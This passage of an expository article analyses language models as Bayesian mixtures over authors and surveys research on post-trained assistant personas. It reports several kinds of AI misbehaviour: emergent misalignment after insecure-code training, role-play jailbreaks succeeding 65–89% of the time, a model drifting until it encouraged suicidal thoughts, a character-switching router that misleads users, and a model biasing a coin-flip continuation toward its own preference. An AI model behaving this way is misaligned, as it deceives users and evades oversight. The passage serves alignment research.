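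Kang and colleagues think post-training changes the formula. Developers want an assistant to give similar answers to the same prompt in a consistent voice, so the personality in z becomes largely independent of the dialogue, and p(z | c) varies only in other respects, such as goals. They support the contrast with experiments on base models and their post-trained versions, but the derivation applies only to the base models.

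### How one word changes the weights

After the first word of a newsletter, Bayes' rule gives new weights:

| | At the prompt | After "We" | After "Today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Carla | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.55 bits | 1.03 bits |

"Today" supports Anna, who was already the most probable author, so the entropy falls. "We" counts against Anna and brings the three writers' probabilities closer together, so the entropy rises. The average entropy over the two cases is 0.43 × 1.55 + 0.57 × 1.03, or 1.25 bits. The average fall of 0.23 bits is the mutual information from the loss table. On average, knowing the word gives as much information about the author as knowing the author gives about the word.

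A researcher who tracks author entropy along a single text should therefore expect some increases, even from an exact Bayesian predictor.

### Drawing words and drawing a writer

The two-step procedure of Kang and colleagues produces exactly the same distribution of texts as a language model's word-by-word sampling, if the model is an ideal predictor sampled at temperature 1. This holds even though word-by-word sampling never draws a speaker.

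The first two sentences of a newsletter illustrate this. A model generating word by word opens the first sentence with "We" with probability 0.43. Its weights then shift to those in the table, so the probability that the second sentence also opens with "We" is 0.23 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.9, or 0.598. The probability that both do is 0.43 × 0.598 = 0.257. If someone instead draws one writer at the start and lets that person write both sentences, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.9², which is also 0.257.

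The match holds for every text. Each prediction of the mixture is a ratio, the total probability of the text with the new word divided by the total probability of the text without it:

p(w₂ | w₁) = p(w₁, w₂) / p(w₁)

When we multiply the ratios for successive words, each denominator cancels the numerator before it. This leaves only p(text), the sum over authors of p(author) × p(text | author), which is the probability of producing the text by drawing an author once and writing as that author throughout. The equivalence fails at temperatures other than 1, because the program no longer draws words from the model's own probabilities.

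As a text gets longer, one writer therefore comes to hold nearly all the weight. After ten sentences that all open with "We", Carla has 99.6% of it, and after ten that open with "Today", Anna has 99.5%. About half of the model's long newsletters will read like Anna's, 30% like Ben's and 20% like Carla's, matching the writers' weights at the prompt.

In general, the predictions converge more reliably than the weights. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source as the text grows. Ortega and colleagues note that the weights need not converge. Writers with identical habits would all keep some weight indefinitely, like the hard-to-distinguish concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory.

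The equivalence is between probabilities, so it can't be used to infer when a network settles on an author internally. It also allows the author's personality to change. If z includes a mood that changes, the equivalent procedure draws a sequence of moods instead of a single one.

### A mixture and a blended voice

A blended voice would come from a predictor that averaged the three writers once and kept the average. It would open every sentence with "We" with probability 0.43, whatever it had written before. On the first word it is identical to the mixture. Over longer texts the two come apart:

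| | Mixture | Blended voice |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence opens with "We" | 43% | 43% |
| First two sentences both do | 25.7% | 18.5% |
| First ten sentences all do | 7.0% | 0.02% |
| Typical number in 100 sentences | About 20, 50 or 90 | About 43 |

The blended voice matches none of the three writers. Its newsletters all have similar proportions of "We" and "Today", while the mixture's newsletters fall into three groups, one for each writer. The difference shows up across many continuations of the same prompt, or in how the probability of the second opening depends on the first.

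The mixture averages the writers' probabilities. Averaging their logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, amounts to multiplying the writers' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that writer's weight. This keeps only the words that every writer might use. In the coffee example, where only the advertiser could write "ours", the mixture gave the word a probability of 0.10, but a logit average would give it zero.

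Even good data on continuations may not identify the writers if the texts are short. On a single word, Ben's even split between "We" and "Today" is indistinguishable from a 4 to 3 mixture of Anna's and Carla's habits. Removing Ben and dividing his weight between the other two in that ratio leaves the probability of "We" at 0.43 but lowers the author entropy from 1.49 bits to 0.91. The second word begins to separate the two descriptions, because the probability of two "We" openings is 25.7% with Ben and 29.3% without him. An estimate of author entropy based only on next-word probabilities therefore depends heavily on which writers the researcher assumed.

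### Average weights and the "Waluigi effect"

When the model writes the text itself, each author's weight stays the same on average. Carla's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.42 after "We" and falls to 0.04 after "Today", but "We" is the less likely word, and 0.43 × 0.42 + 0.57 × 0.04 comes to 0.20 again. This holds for any author and any set of words:

sum over words of p(word) × p(author | word) = p(author)

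Each term on the left is the joint probability of the author and the word, so summing over all words gives the probability of the author. The identity applies again at the next word, so it covers texts of any length. Individual texts shift the weight towards one writer or another, but these shifts cancel on average when the model generates the text. They need not cancel when the text comes from outside the model. If Carla herself typed the opening sentences, for example, her weight would tend to rise.

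This identity bears on a well-known argument, made in the March 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, that characters in a model's text drift in one direction. The essay's example is a chatbot character who professes to hate croissants. This character takes the place of the author, and may be sincere (a "luigi") or pretending (a "waluigi"). A pretender might at any moment declare a love of croissants, which a sincere character would never do, so one such line permanently removes the sincere character from the mixture. No line can rule out the pretender, because a pretender can say anything a sincere character can. The essay concludes that any conversation that goes on long enough ends with the pretender.

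*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later response, calls this claim the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". The Waluigi effect itself is the separate claim that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. The identity concerns only the collapse conjecture.

Readers tested the conjecture with small examples in the comments on the mega-post. Suppose a sincere character always writes A, a pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. The first word is B with probability 0.25, and the pretender then has all the weight. Otherwise, the pretender's weight falls to 1/3. Its average weight after the first word is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, as the identity requires. After ten A's, the pretender's weight is 1/1025, so B is very unlikely. The probability that a B ever appears is exactly 0.5, the pretender's initial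 weight.

The essay's argument included the sudden jumps towards the pretender but omitted the many small steps the other way. Another commenter reached the same conclusion using two programs that produce strings of digits, pointing out that sampling digit by digit gives the same distribution as choosing a program first and sticking with it. The essay's writer agreed and called the original argument "sloppy".

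Several commenters then defended the conjecture on other grounds. A real model can read only a limited window of text. If the window is ten words, the pretender's weight can never fall below 1/1025, so a B will eventually appear, after 2,050 words on average. In this example, though, the text also returns to the sincere character, because a revealed pretender still writes A half the time and a run of ten A's fills the window after a further 2,046 words on average. The limited window makes characters less stable without favouring either one.

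One commenter's variant does produce a one-way change, because a pretender who has written B writes only B from then on. But the calculation gives the pretender the same initial weight at every point in the text. After thousands of A's, hardly any pretenders would remain undetected, and a model that had learned this would give them far less weight.

A different defence appeals to fiction, where friends may turn out to be villains more often than villains turn out to be friends. An ideal predictor would reproduce that imbalance, so its characters would turn out to be villains more often than friends. This is consistent with the identity, because a story with a twist has one author throughout, and the weight of the authors who write such stories stays constant on average. Any such drift would come from the corpus and occur at the same rate as it does there.

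The essay also cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and never returned to politeness. An ideal mixture could produce the same pattern, because a rude remark rules out a character who is always polite. The conjecture implies that the share of conversations that never turn rude shrinks towards zero as conversations get longer, whereas under the identity, in the two-character example, that share levels off at one half. A collection of only conversations that went wrong cannot be used to estimate it.

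### When an ideal mixture is confidently wrong

The log loss argument shows that the mixture is the best prediction on average over texts, but that prediction can be badly wrong for a particular text. For example, Carla opens one issue in ten with "Today". When she does, her weight drops to 0.04, and the model gives "We" a probability of only 0.30 for her second sentence, when the true figure is 0.9.

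Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, examines this problem in a model with two hidden regimes, which play the part of authors. In one regime the text alternates strictly between 0 and 1. In the other, each digit is the toss of a fair coin. The current regime tends to persist, and the predictor sees only the digits. If π is the weight it gives to the alternating regime, then the probability it gives to another alternation is

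π + ½ × (1 − π) = (1 + π) / 2

Suppose a fair coin happens to produce an alternating run, and π reaches 0.9. The predictor then gives the next alternation a probability of 0.95, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while the actual uncertainty about a coin toss is 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference, here 0.71 bits, a sufficiency gap, and proves that it is positive whenever the coin is the true source and π is above zero. Better training would not remove it, because the predictor is already ideal for the text it can see.

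This is consistent with the mixture being calibrated. If π is correct, nine in ten such runs come from the alternating regime, where the next digit is certain and a prediction with 0.29 bits of entropy is underconfident. Averaged over all ten runs, an observer who knew the regime would have 0.1 bits of uncertainty, compared with the mixture's 0.29. Not knowing the source makes the mixture less confident on average, and it is overconfident only on texts that look typical of a different source.

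A model can have low entropy over authors even when the author it rates most probable did not write the text. A short prompt may happen to resemble the wrong person's writing, which concentrates the posterior on that person. The model's own probabilities do not distinguish this error from a correct identification, because the difference depends on the true source, which the model has no access to.

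Raising the temperature does not help, because it changes how the program uses the prediction without adding information about the source. At a temperature of 2, the probability of alternation in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.81, still far from a coin's 0.5. If the alternating regime is true, the chance of a wrong digit rises from 5% to 19%.

Outside evidence can help if it is reliable enough. Corielli adds a signal that identifies the regime correctly with probability γ, and shows that a signal in favour of the coin makes the coin the more probable source only if γ exceeds π. If π is 0.9, a signal that is right 80% of the time leaves the alternating regime with a probability of 0.69. One that is right 95% of the time reduces that probability to 0.32 and the gap to about 0.08 bits, and only a perfect signal closes the gap. A byline in a prompt could be such a signal, but the model must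 have learned what it means. A byline in a format that never appeared in training might identify the writer to a human reader without affecting the model's predictions.

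## The case for one default writer

A chatbot answers almost everyone in the same polite, helpful voice. On one view, this is because a model deals with an unstated author by settling on a single character and staying with it. This could happen during sampling or post-training, or a developer could aim for it deliberately. These routes affect the author posterior differently.

### What low temperature selects

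At a low temperature, a language model nearly always picks the most likely word, but this may not be the word the most likely writer would use. For example, writer A has a weight of 0.4 and always begins with the word x, while writers B and C have weights of 0.3 each and always begin with y. The most likely first word is then y, with a probability of 0.6, even though A is the most likely writer.

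| Temperature | Probability of x (writer A) | Probability of y (writers B and C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Once the model has produced y, A's weight drops to zero and B and C have 0.5 each. Lowering the temperature has almost eliminated A, the author who was most probable at the start.

Word-by-word selection favours openings that several writers share. Searching for the most likely whole text favours writers who repeat themselves, so it would not reliably find the most probable author either. Suppose writers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If each always produces one text of their own, the search finds A's. But if A chooses equally among ten texts, each has a probability of only 0.04, and the search returns B's or C's text instead.

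Low temperature can also make a text look more settled as it goes on. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text. At a temperature of 1, the entropy of the next word stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures it fell steadily, because the accumulating likely words made the next ones easier to predict. This fall comes from the sampling setting, which doesn't change the model's distribution at the prompt.

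### Post-training as evidence about a character

Post-training changes the distribution itself. The fullest account of how this could produce a default writer is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026. It starts from a base model that has learned a distribution over personas, or characters modelled on real people, fictional figures and AI systems. In a dialogue with a user, the model predicts the lines of a character called "the Assistant", and the distribution includes hypotheses that this character is helpful, rude or manipulative.

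Each post-training example pairs an input with a response. In the persona selection model, that pair is evidence about the Assistant's persona. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that response gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is a posterior distribution over personas, and the traits of those personas largely determine how the post-trained model behaves. Marks and colleagues therefore advise developers to ask what sort of person would give a response, as well as whether they want the model to give it.

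Proponents of the persona selection model cite emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects, as their main evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. To see how the persona selection model explains both results, suppose a careful character slips an unrequested security flaw into an answer with probability 0.001, a careless one with probability 0.1 and a malicious one with probability 0.5, and that all three are equally likely to write a flaw on request. Training on unrequested flaws then favors the malicious character most, while training on requested flaws favors none of the three.

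| The Assistant is | Before training | After one unrequested flaw | After three unrequested flaws | After three requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Readers debated this explanation when Marks and colleagues posted it on the forum LessWrong. One objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people with little training, so one could have used the same theory to predict that the model would stay benign. This reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and pointed to a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. The reader conceded that this result was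 harder to explain away.

In the table, base rates favour the careless character after one flaw, but repeated flaws outweigh the base rates if malicious people insert flaws more consistently than careless people do. The argument therefore depends on the size of that difference, which is hard to establish after the fact, so the objection about advance predictions has merit.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, though both may be true. Training on insecure code may damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. When the original models played an openly toxic character, their scores for care and fairness fell. The models trained on insecure code kept high scores on both, which would be surprising if they had simply switched to a malicious character.

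In describing the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues also say that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas rather than a single fixed writer, and that the conversation can shift this distribution further. For example, a prompt full of cases in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can outweigh its training to refuse. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, that the model may portray the Assistant badly, and that the Assistant's traits may not explain everything the system does.

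The model can also drop the Assistant character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as a fragment of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem. In a chat, the formatting marks the next turn as the Assistant's, so even a prompt that seems to leave its author unstated identifies one. A model could therefore have a consistent voice in chats and still draw on a broad mixture of writers elsewhere.

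### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the internal states of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each model 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged which answers stayed in role, and the researchers averaged the internal state over those answers to get a vector for the role. They did the same for answers the models gave without a role.

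They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between models. Bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The ordinary assistant was within 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average internal state for ordinary answers minus the average for role-played ones. This axis points in a similar direction to the leading one.

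Steering along the axis changed which character the models adopted. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model developed at Alibaba. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

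The axis partly exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axes they had found in post-trained models and applied them to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using openings such as "My job is to". When they steered towards the assistant, the completions had more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. Base models therefore already represent something like a helpful professional, but this doesn't make that professional their default writer. The completions varied so much that the researchers had to summarise each one before they could choose categories.

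Context can move even post-trained models away from the default writer. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. In Bayesian terms, the default looks more like a strong prior than a fixed writer, because evidence in the prompt can still overcome it.

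### The assistant as a point of comparison

A strong prior on the assistant might also affect how a model judges who wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries, either in its default role or as one of the characters, and answered whether it had written them. In its default role, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's.

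The characters' judgements of one another were lopsided. As the pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries. As the dragon, it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's. G. first tried to predict these judgements by comparing how uncertain the model was when reading as the judging character and as the character who had actually written the text. For the most distinctive judges, this failed. A comparison with the assistant worked better:

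advantage = H(text read as the assistant) − H(text read as the judging character)

H is the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions as it reads a text. The pirate tends to claim a text, no matter who wrote it, if the model's predictions are more certain when it reads as the pirate than when it reads as the assistant. G. then replaced the assistant in the formula with each of 22 other characters. The assistant was among the three best of the 23 points of comparison for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it ranked 15th or lower for judges who resembled it.

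G. speculates that the model runs a Bayesian test of whether the current character or the assistant wrote the text. The assistant would be the alternative because it is the one other character the model can represent whatever role the prompt assigns. On this reading, the model defaults to the assistant as the writer when the prompt supplies no other.

In another experiment that fits this idea, the model answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then scored each answer under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Over roughly the first 20 tokens, surprisal was two to three times as high as under the matching role. The gap then narrowed, as it would if the model started with most of the probability on the assistant and gradually shifted it by Bayesian updating. But the instruction named the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show which author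 is most probable when the prompt names none. Any predictor that adapts to style would also show a narrowing gap.

The evidence for the test itself is correlational and comes from one model. For characters left out of the fitting, G.'s predicted judgements had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual ones. Entropy is also a rough stand-in for the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. For example, the model's entropy was very low on famous passages, but it still correctly denied writing them.

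### Reasons for a consistent voice

Developers may want a default writer regardless of what a base model would do. Kang and colleagues describe a consistent voice as an aim of post-training. Such a voice lets a company test a product and expect its customers to see much the same behaviour.

Another reason is safety. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B and the other models play a role in the first turn, then asked them harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often a harmful answer followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. Distance is only part of the explanation, since the "angel" and "demon" roles lay about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant and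 eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues therefore tested a way to keep a model close to its default writer. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the part of the model's internal state that lies along the assistant axis. If that part falls below the minimum, the program raises it to the minimum, and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

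People may also prefer the default. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 situations in which someone wanted advice. Human advisers varied their approach with the situation, while three leading models defaulted to a single reassuring persona. Yet in a blinded study with 178 participants, experienced advice-givers ranked an ordinary post-trained model above three models trained to imitate human replies. The advice-givers expected people to like the ordinary model's advice more at the time and benefit more from it later.

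### The cost to simulation

A single default writer represents a varied population poorly. Kang and colleagues argue that training a model to be a good assistant systematically makes it worse at simulating people, and they report that post-trained models give less varied replies. In one of their tests, models played a traveller with a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model each gave a short, friendly reply, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with COVID precautions and outdoor seating.

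Across model families, post-trained models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this gap comes from the counting method. Post-trained models copied the wording of their lists, so their preferences were easier to detect than those that base models paraphrased.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested the same claim on a much larger scale. Their dataset contains nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it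 grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

This result also helps to distinguish post-training from lowering the temperature, which makes the likeliest answer likelier but doesn't change which answer that is. If post-training did only this, the likeliest answer would match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it did not, so post-training seems to change which answers are likeliest as well as how strongly the model favours them.

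Telling a model whom to simulate did little to reverse the loss. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education, predictions of that person's responses changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations, for base and post-trained models alike. Further training can help, however, so the loss depends on what post-training rewards. Centaur, a model trained on part of the data, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) likewise found that models trained to play the user did so better than assistants instructed to, and that a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

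Kang and colleagues propose a compromise called a tandem model. A base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model picks one without rewriting it. The variety comes from the base model's mixture of speakers, and the post-trained model only filters out replies that don't fit the conversation. This arrangement had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. It can simulate a person coherently in a dialogue, but it doesn't provide the single reliable character that a product's developer may want.

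### What a default implies about agency

A mixture of possible writers has no single set of goals. If a model splits its weight equally between a writer who wants to sell coffee and one who wants people to give it up, a given continuation may reflect either aim, but neither aim persists across continuations. A default character has the same aims in every conversation. If those aims persist even when the prompt changes the speaker or the format, it is unclear whether they still belong to the character or have become goals of the system that produces it.

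Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has agency of its own. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about what one prefers. On what they call the operating system view, the network only runs a simulation, and all the agency belongs to the characters in it. At the other extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

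Their intermediate view involves a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch from a character whose knowledge runs to 2025 to one whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, each character would be honest, but the system would still mislead users. A researcher who correctly identified the author of every answer would find no deceptive author, because the deception would lie in the rule for switching between characters.

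One experiment by Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of the message, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

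A pure predictor of coin flips would not do this, but the result fits all the main views. The network may have acquired preferences of its own. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the model writes. The message also kept the format of a chat, so the context still suggested the Assistant. The cat-poem prompt had no such format, and its continuation showed no sign of the Assistant's goals. Marks and colleagues say this is typical and count it as evidence against the strong shoggoth view.

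G. and Lindsey argue that post-training may change a model's relation to its default character. In the post-trained models they tested, next-word entropy was three to four times lower when a model was continuing its own text than when it was reading other text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, entropy was lowest when the default Assistant had written the text. The base model showed no comparable preference for its own text. The post-trained model also tended to settle on a topic before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey interpret these findings as a shift from simulating a character to "enacting" it, in which the model treats its words as actions that will shape what it reads next. Low entropy doesn't by itself show that a model has goals, because it could also result from heavy training on the Assistant's lines. They leave the mechanism open.

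More reinforcement learning could make it harder to distinguish the character from the model. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that such training makes a model steadily less like a text predictor. On this view, the goals would still be the Assistant's, but the Assistant would come to resemble no one in the original corpus. Marks and colleagues agree that larger-scale post-training creates more room for agency outside any persona, but they did not find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. If the reader is right, a model could be almost certain about its author, and knowing about the writers in its corpus would still reveal little about what that author wants.

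## Whether the predictions of language models obey Bayes' rule

Proponents of the mixture view and the default-writer view usually assume that a model weighs possible authors by Bayes' rule. Critics have tested this assumption on coin flips and other simple data, where probability theory determines what a Bayesian predictor must do. Language models violate some of these requirements. Defenders of the Bayesian account reply that the violations are often small or temporary.

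### What Bayes' rule requires of a coin predictor

Suppose a predictor initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) on the next flip. The predictor therefore gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. It gives heads, tails, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable, meaning that the order of the flips doesn't affect its probability.

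De Finetti's theorem shows that if a predictor treats an unlimited sequence of coin flips as exchangeable, meaning that reordering the flips doesn't change their probability, then some prior over the coin's bias reproduces all its predictions through Bayes' rule. The predictor need not contain anything that represents the bias. If reordering the flips does change their probability, no prior over biases can reproduce the predictions.

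Exchangeability has a consequence that is easier to test, the martingale property:

p(flip n + 1 is heads | first n flips) = p(flip n + k is heads | first n flips)

After 15 heads in 50 flips, the predictor above gives heads a probability of 16/52, or 0.31, on flip 51. If it then generates flips 51 to 99 itself, its forecast for flip 100 will be higher in some runs and lower in others, but the average over runs is still 0.31 because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. Similarly, the weight an ideal predictor gives to each possible author stays the same on average as it writes.

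A predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, a predictor could start with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, count the first flip once and the second flip three times, and use the resulting share of heads as its forecast. Under its own probabilities, its expected next forecast always equals its current one, yet it gives tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/9 and the same flips in the order heads, tails, heads only 1/18. A martingale test can therefore rule out exact Bayesian inference about the coin but can't establish it.

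When the property holds, the forecast converges in each long run of generated flips, usually to a different value in each run. The distribution of these final values is called the martingale posterior, and for an exact Bayesian predictor it matches the ordinary posterior over the coin's bias. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the martingale posterior from a small transformer trained on flips of coins with random biases. They gave the network 32 flips with 5 heads, had it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18.

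Long runs are necessary because very different beliefs can produce the same single forecast, as with the newsletter writers. A predictor that splits its weight evenly between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin gives heads the same probability on the first flip as a predictor certain that the coin is fair, but it generates only runs of all heads or all tails. Researchers could similarly use sampled continuations to estimate author entropy.

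### Tests on generated data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the best-known case against the Bayesian account. It illustrates the practical stakes with a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the company's decision may depend on the invented data. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucinations".

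They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all now several generations old. Each model read a set of observations from a known source and generated more. Three statistics described the results:

- T1 measures whether the average forecast changes between the start of a generated sequence and later points.
- T2 measures whether one generated value predicts the direction of later changes.
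- T3 measures how much estimates of the source's hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias, differ between generated sequences. With four times as many observations, this spread should roughly halve.

Falck and colleagues computed the same statistics for a reference Bayesian model and checked whether the language models' values fell within its range of random variation. The table gives the main results for T1 and T2.

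| Data | Observations | Generated values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Text records of a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

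In other settings with normally distributed numbers, GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian model. On T3, the spread for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B shrank too slowly as observations accumulated, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closest to the Bayesian pattern.

With 50 or more observations, any reasonable prior leads to nearly the same predictions, so defenders of the Bayesian account cannot explain the failures in these tests by proposing a different prior.

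The drift in long sequences is harder to interpret because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a model has a 1% chance per step of losing track of the task, it will do so in 22% of sequences of 25 steps and 63% of sequences of 100. Long sequences can therefore fail even if the model's inference is nearly always sound. The researchers kept the generated sequences fairly short and designed their checks to be robust to outliers for this reason. But the failures on normally distributed numbers and text records occurred in sequences only half as long as the observed data, so accumulated errors explain them less convincingly.

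Post-training may also contribute to the departures from Bayes' rule. On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and developers had trained the last two to follow instructions. The results are therefore weaker evidence that Bayes' rule fails for base models, to which the log loss argument directly applies.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) extends the criticism to simulated survey respondents. A researcher who generates 200 respondents one after another in the same prompt needs the model's initial forecast for the 200th to match its initial forecast for the 20th. Madden recommends generating each respondent independently, which avoids the problem. She also argues that a language model cannot update a posterior because its weights are fixed after training. This does not follow, since a network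 with fixed weights can still adapt through its activations.

### The cost of order effects

Transformers are sensitive to order partly because they receive information about each token's position. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this sensitivity as a clear violation of exchangeability. It adds that some earlier work assumed exchangeability in order to estimate the topics of texts from language models.

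Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data. They argue that the more useful measure is how much those effects worsen predictions. Their unit is code length, the number of bits a program would need to store the data using the model's predictions, which equals the total log loss. For examples whose order carries no information, they split the average cost in two:

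average over orders of KL(b ‖ q) = KL(b ‖ average q) + J

Here b is the Bayesian prediction, q is the model's prediction for one order, and J is the extra loss from using a single order instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose b gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the model gives 0.4 for one order of the flips and 0.6 for the other. The average equals b, and J is only 0.03 bits. If the model gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, J is 0.74 bits. Any order effect violates exchangeability, but the extra loss depends on the size of the effect.

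Chlon and colleagues tested two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. After 256 coin flips, the models' log loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip higher than that of the Bayesian predictions. For random sequences of four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits per symbol. With less data, the 7B model's predictions could be much further from the Bayesian ones, even after averaging over different orders of the data.

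| Examples in the prompt | Coin flips | Four symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 bits | 0.116 bits |
| 16 | 0.015 bits | 0.050 bits |
| 64 | 0.009 bits | 0.015 bits |
| 256 | 0.002 bits | 0.005 bits |

These distances leave out the probability the model assigned to invalid continuations. That probability was under 0.2% at 256 examples, but at four examples it was 9% for coins and 14% for four symbols. An underspecified prompt is more like the top rows of the table, because it provides little evidence about its author.

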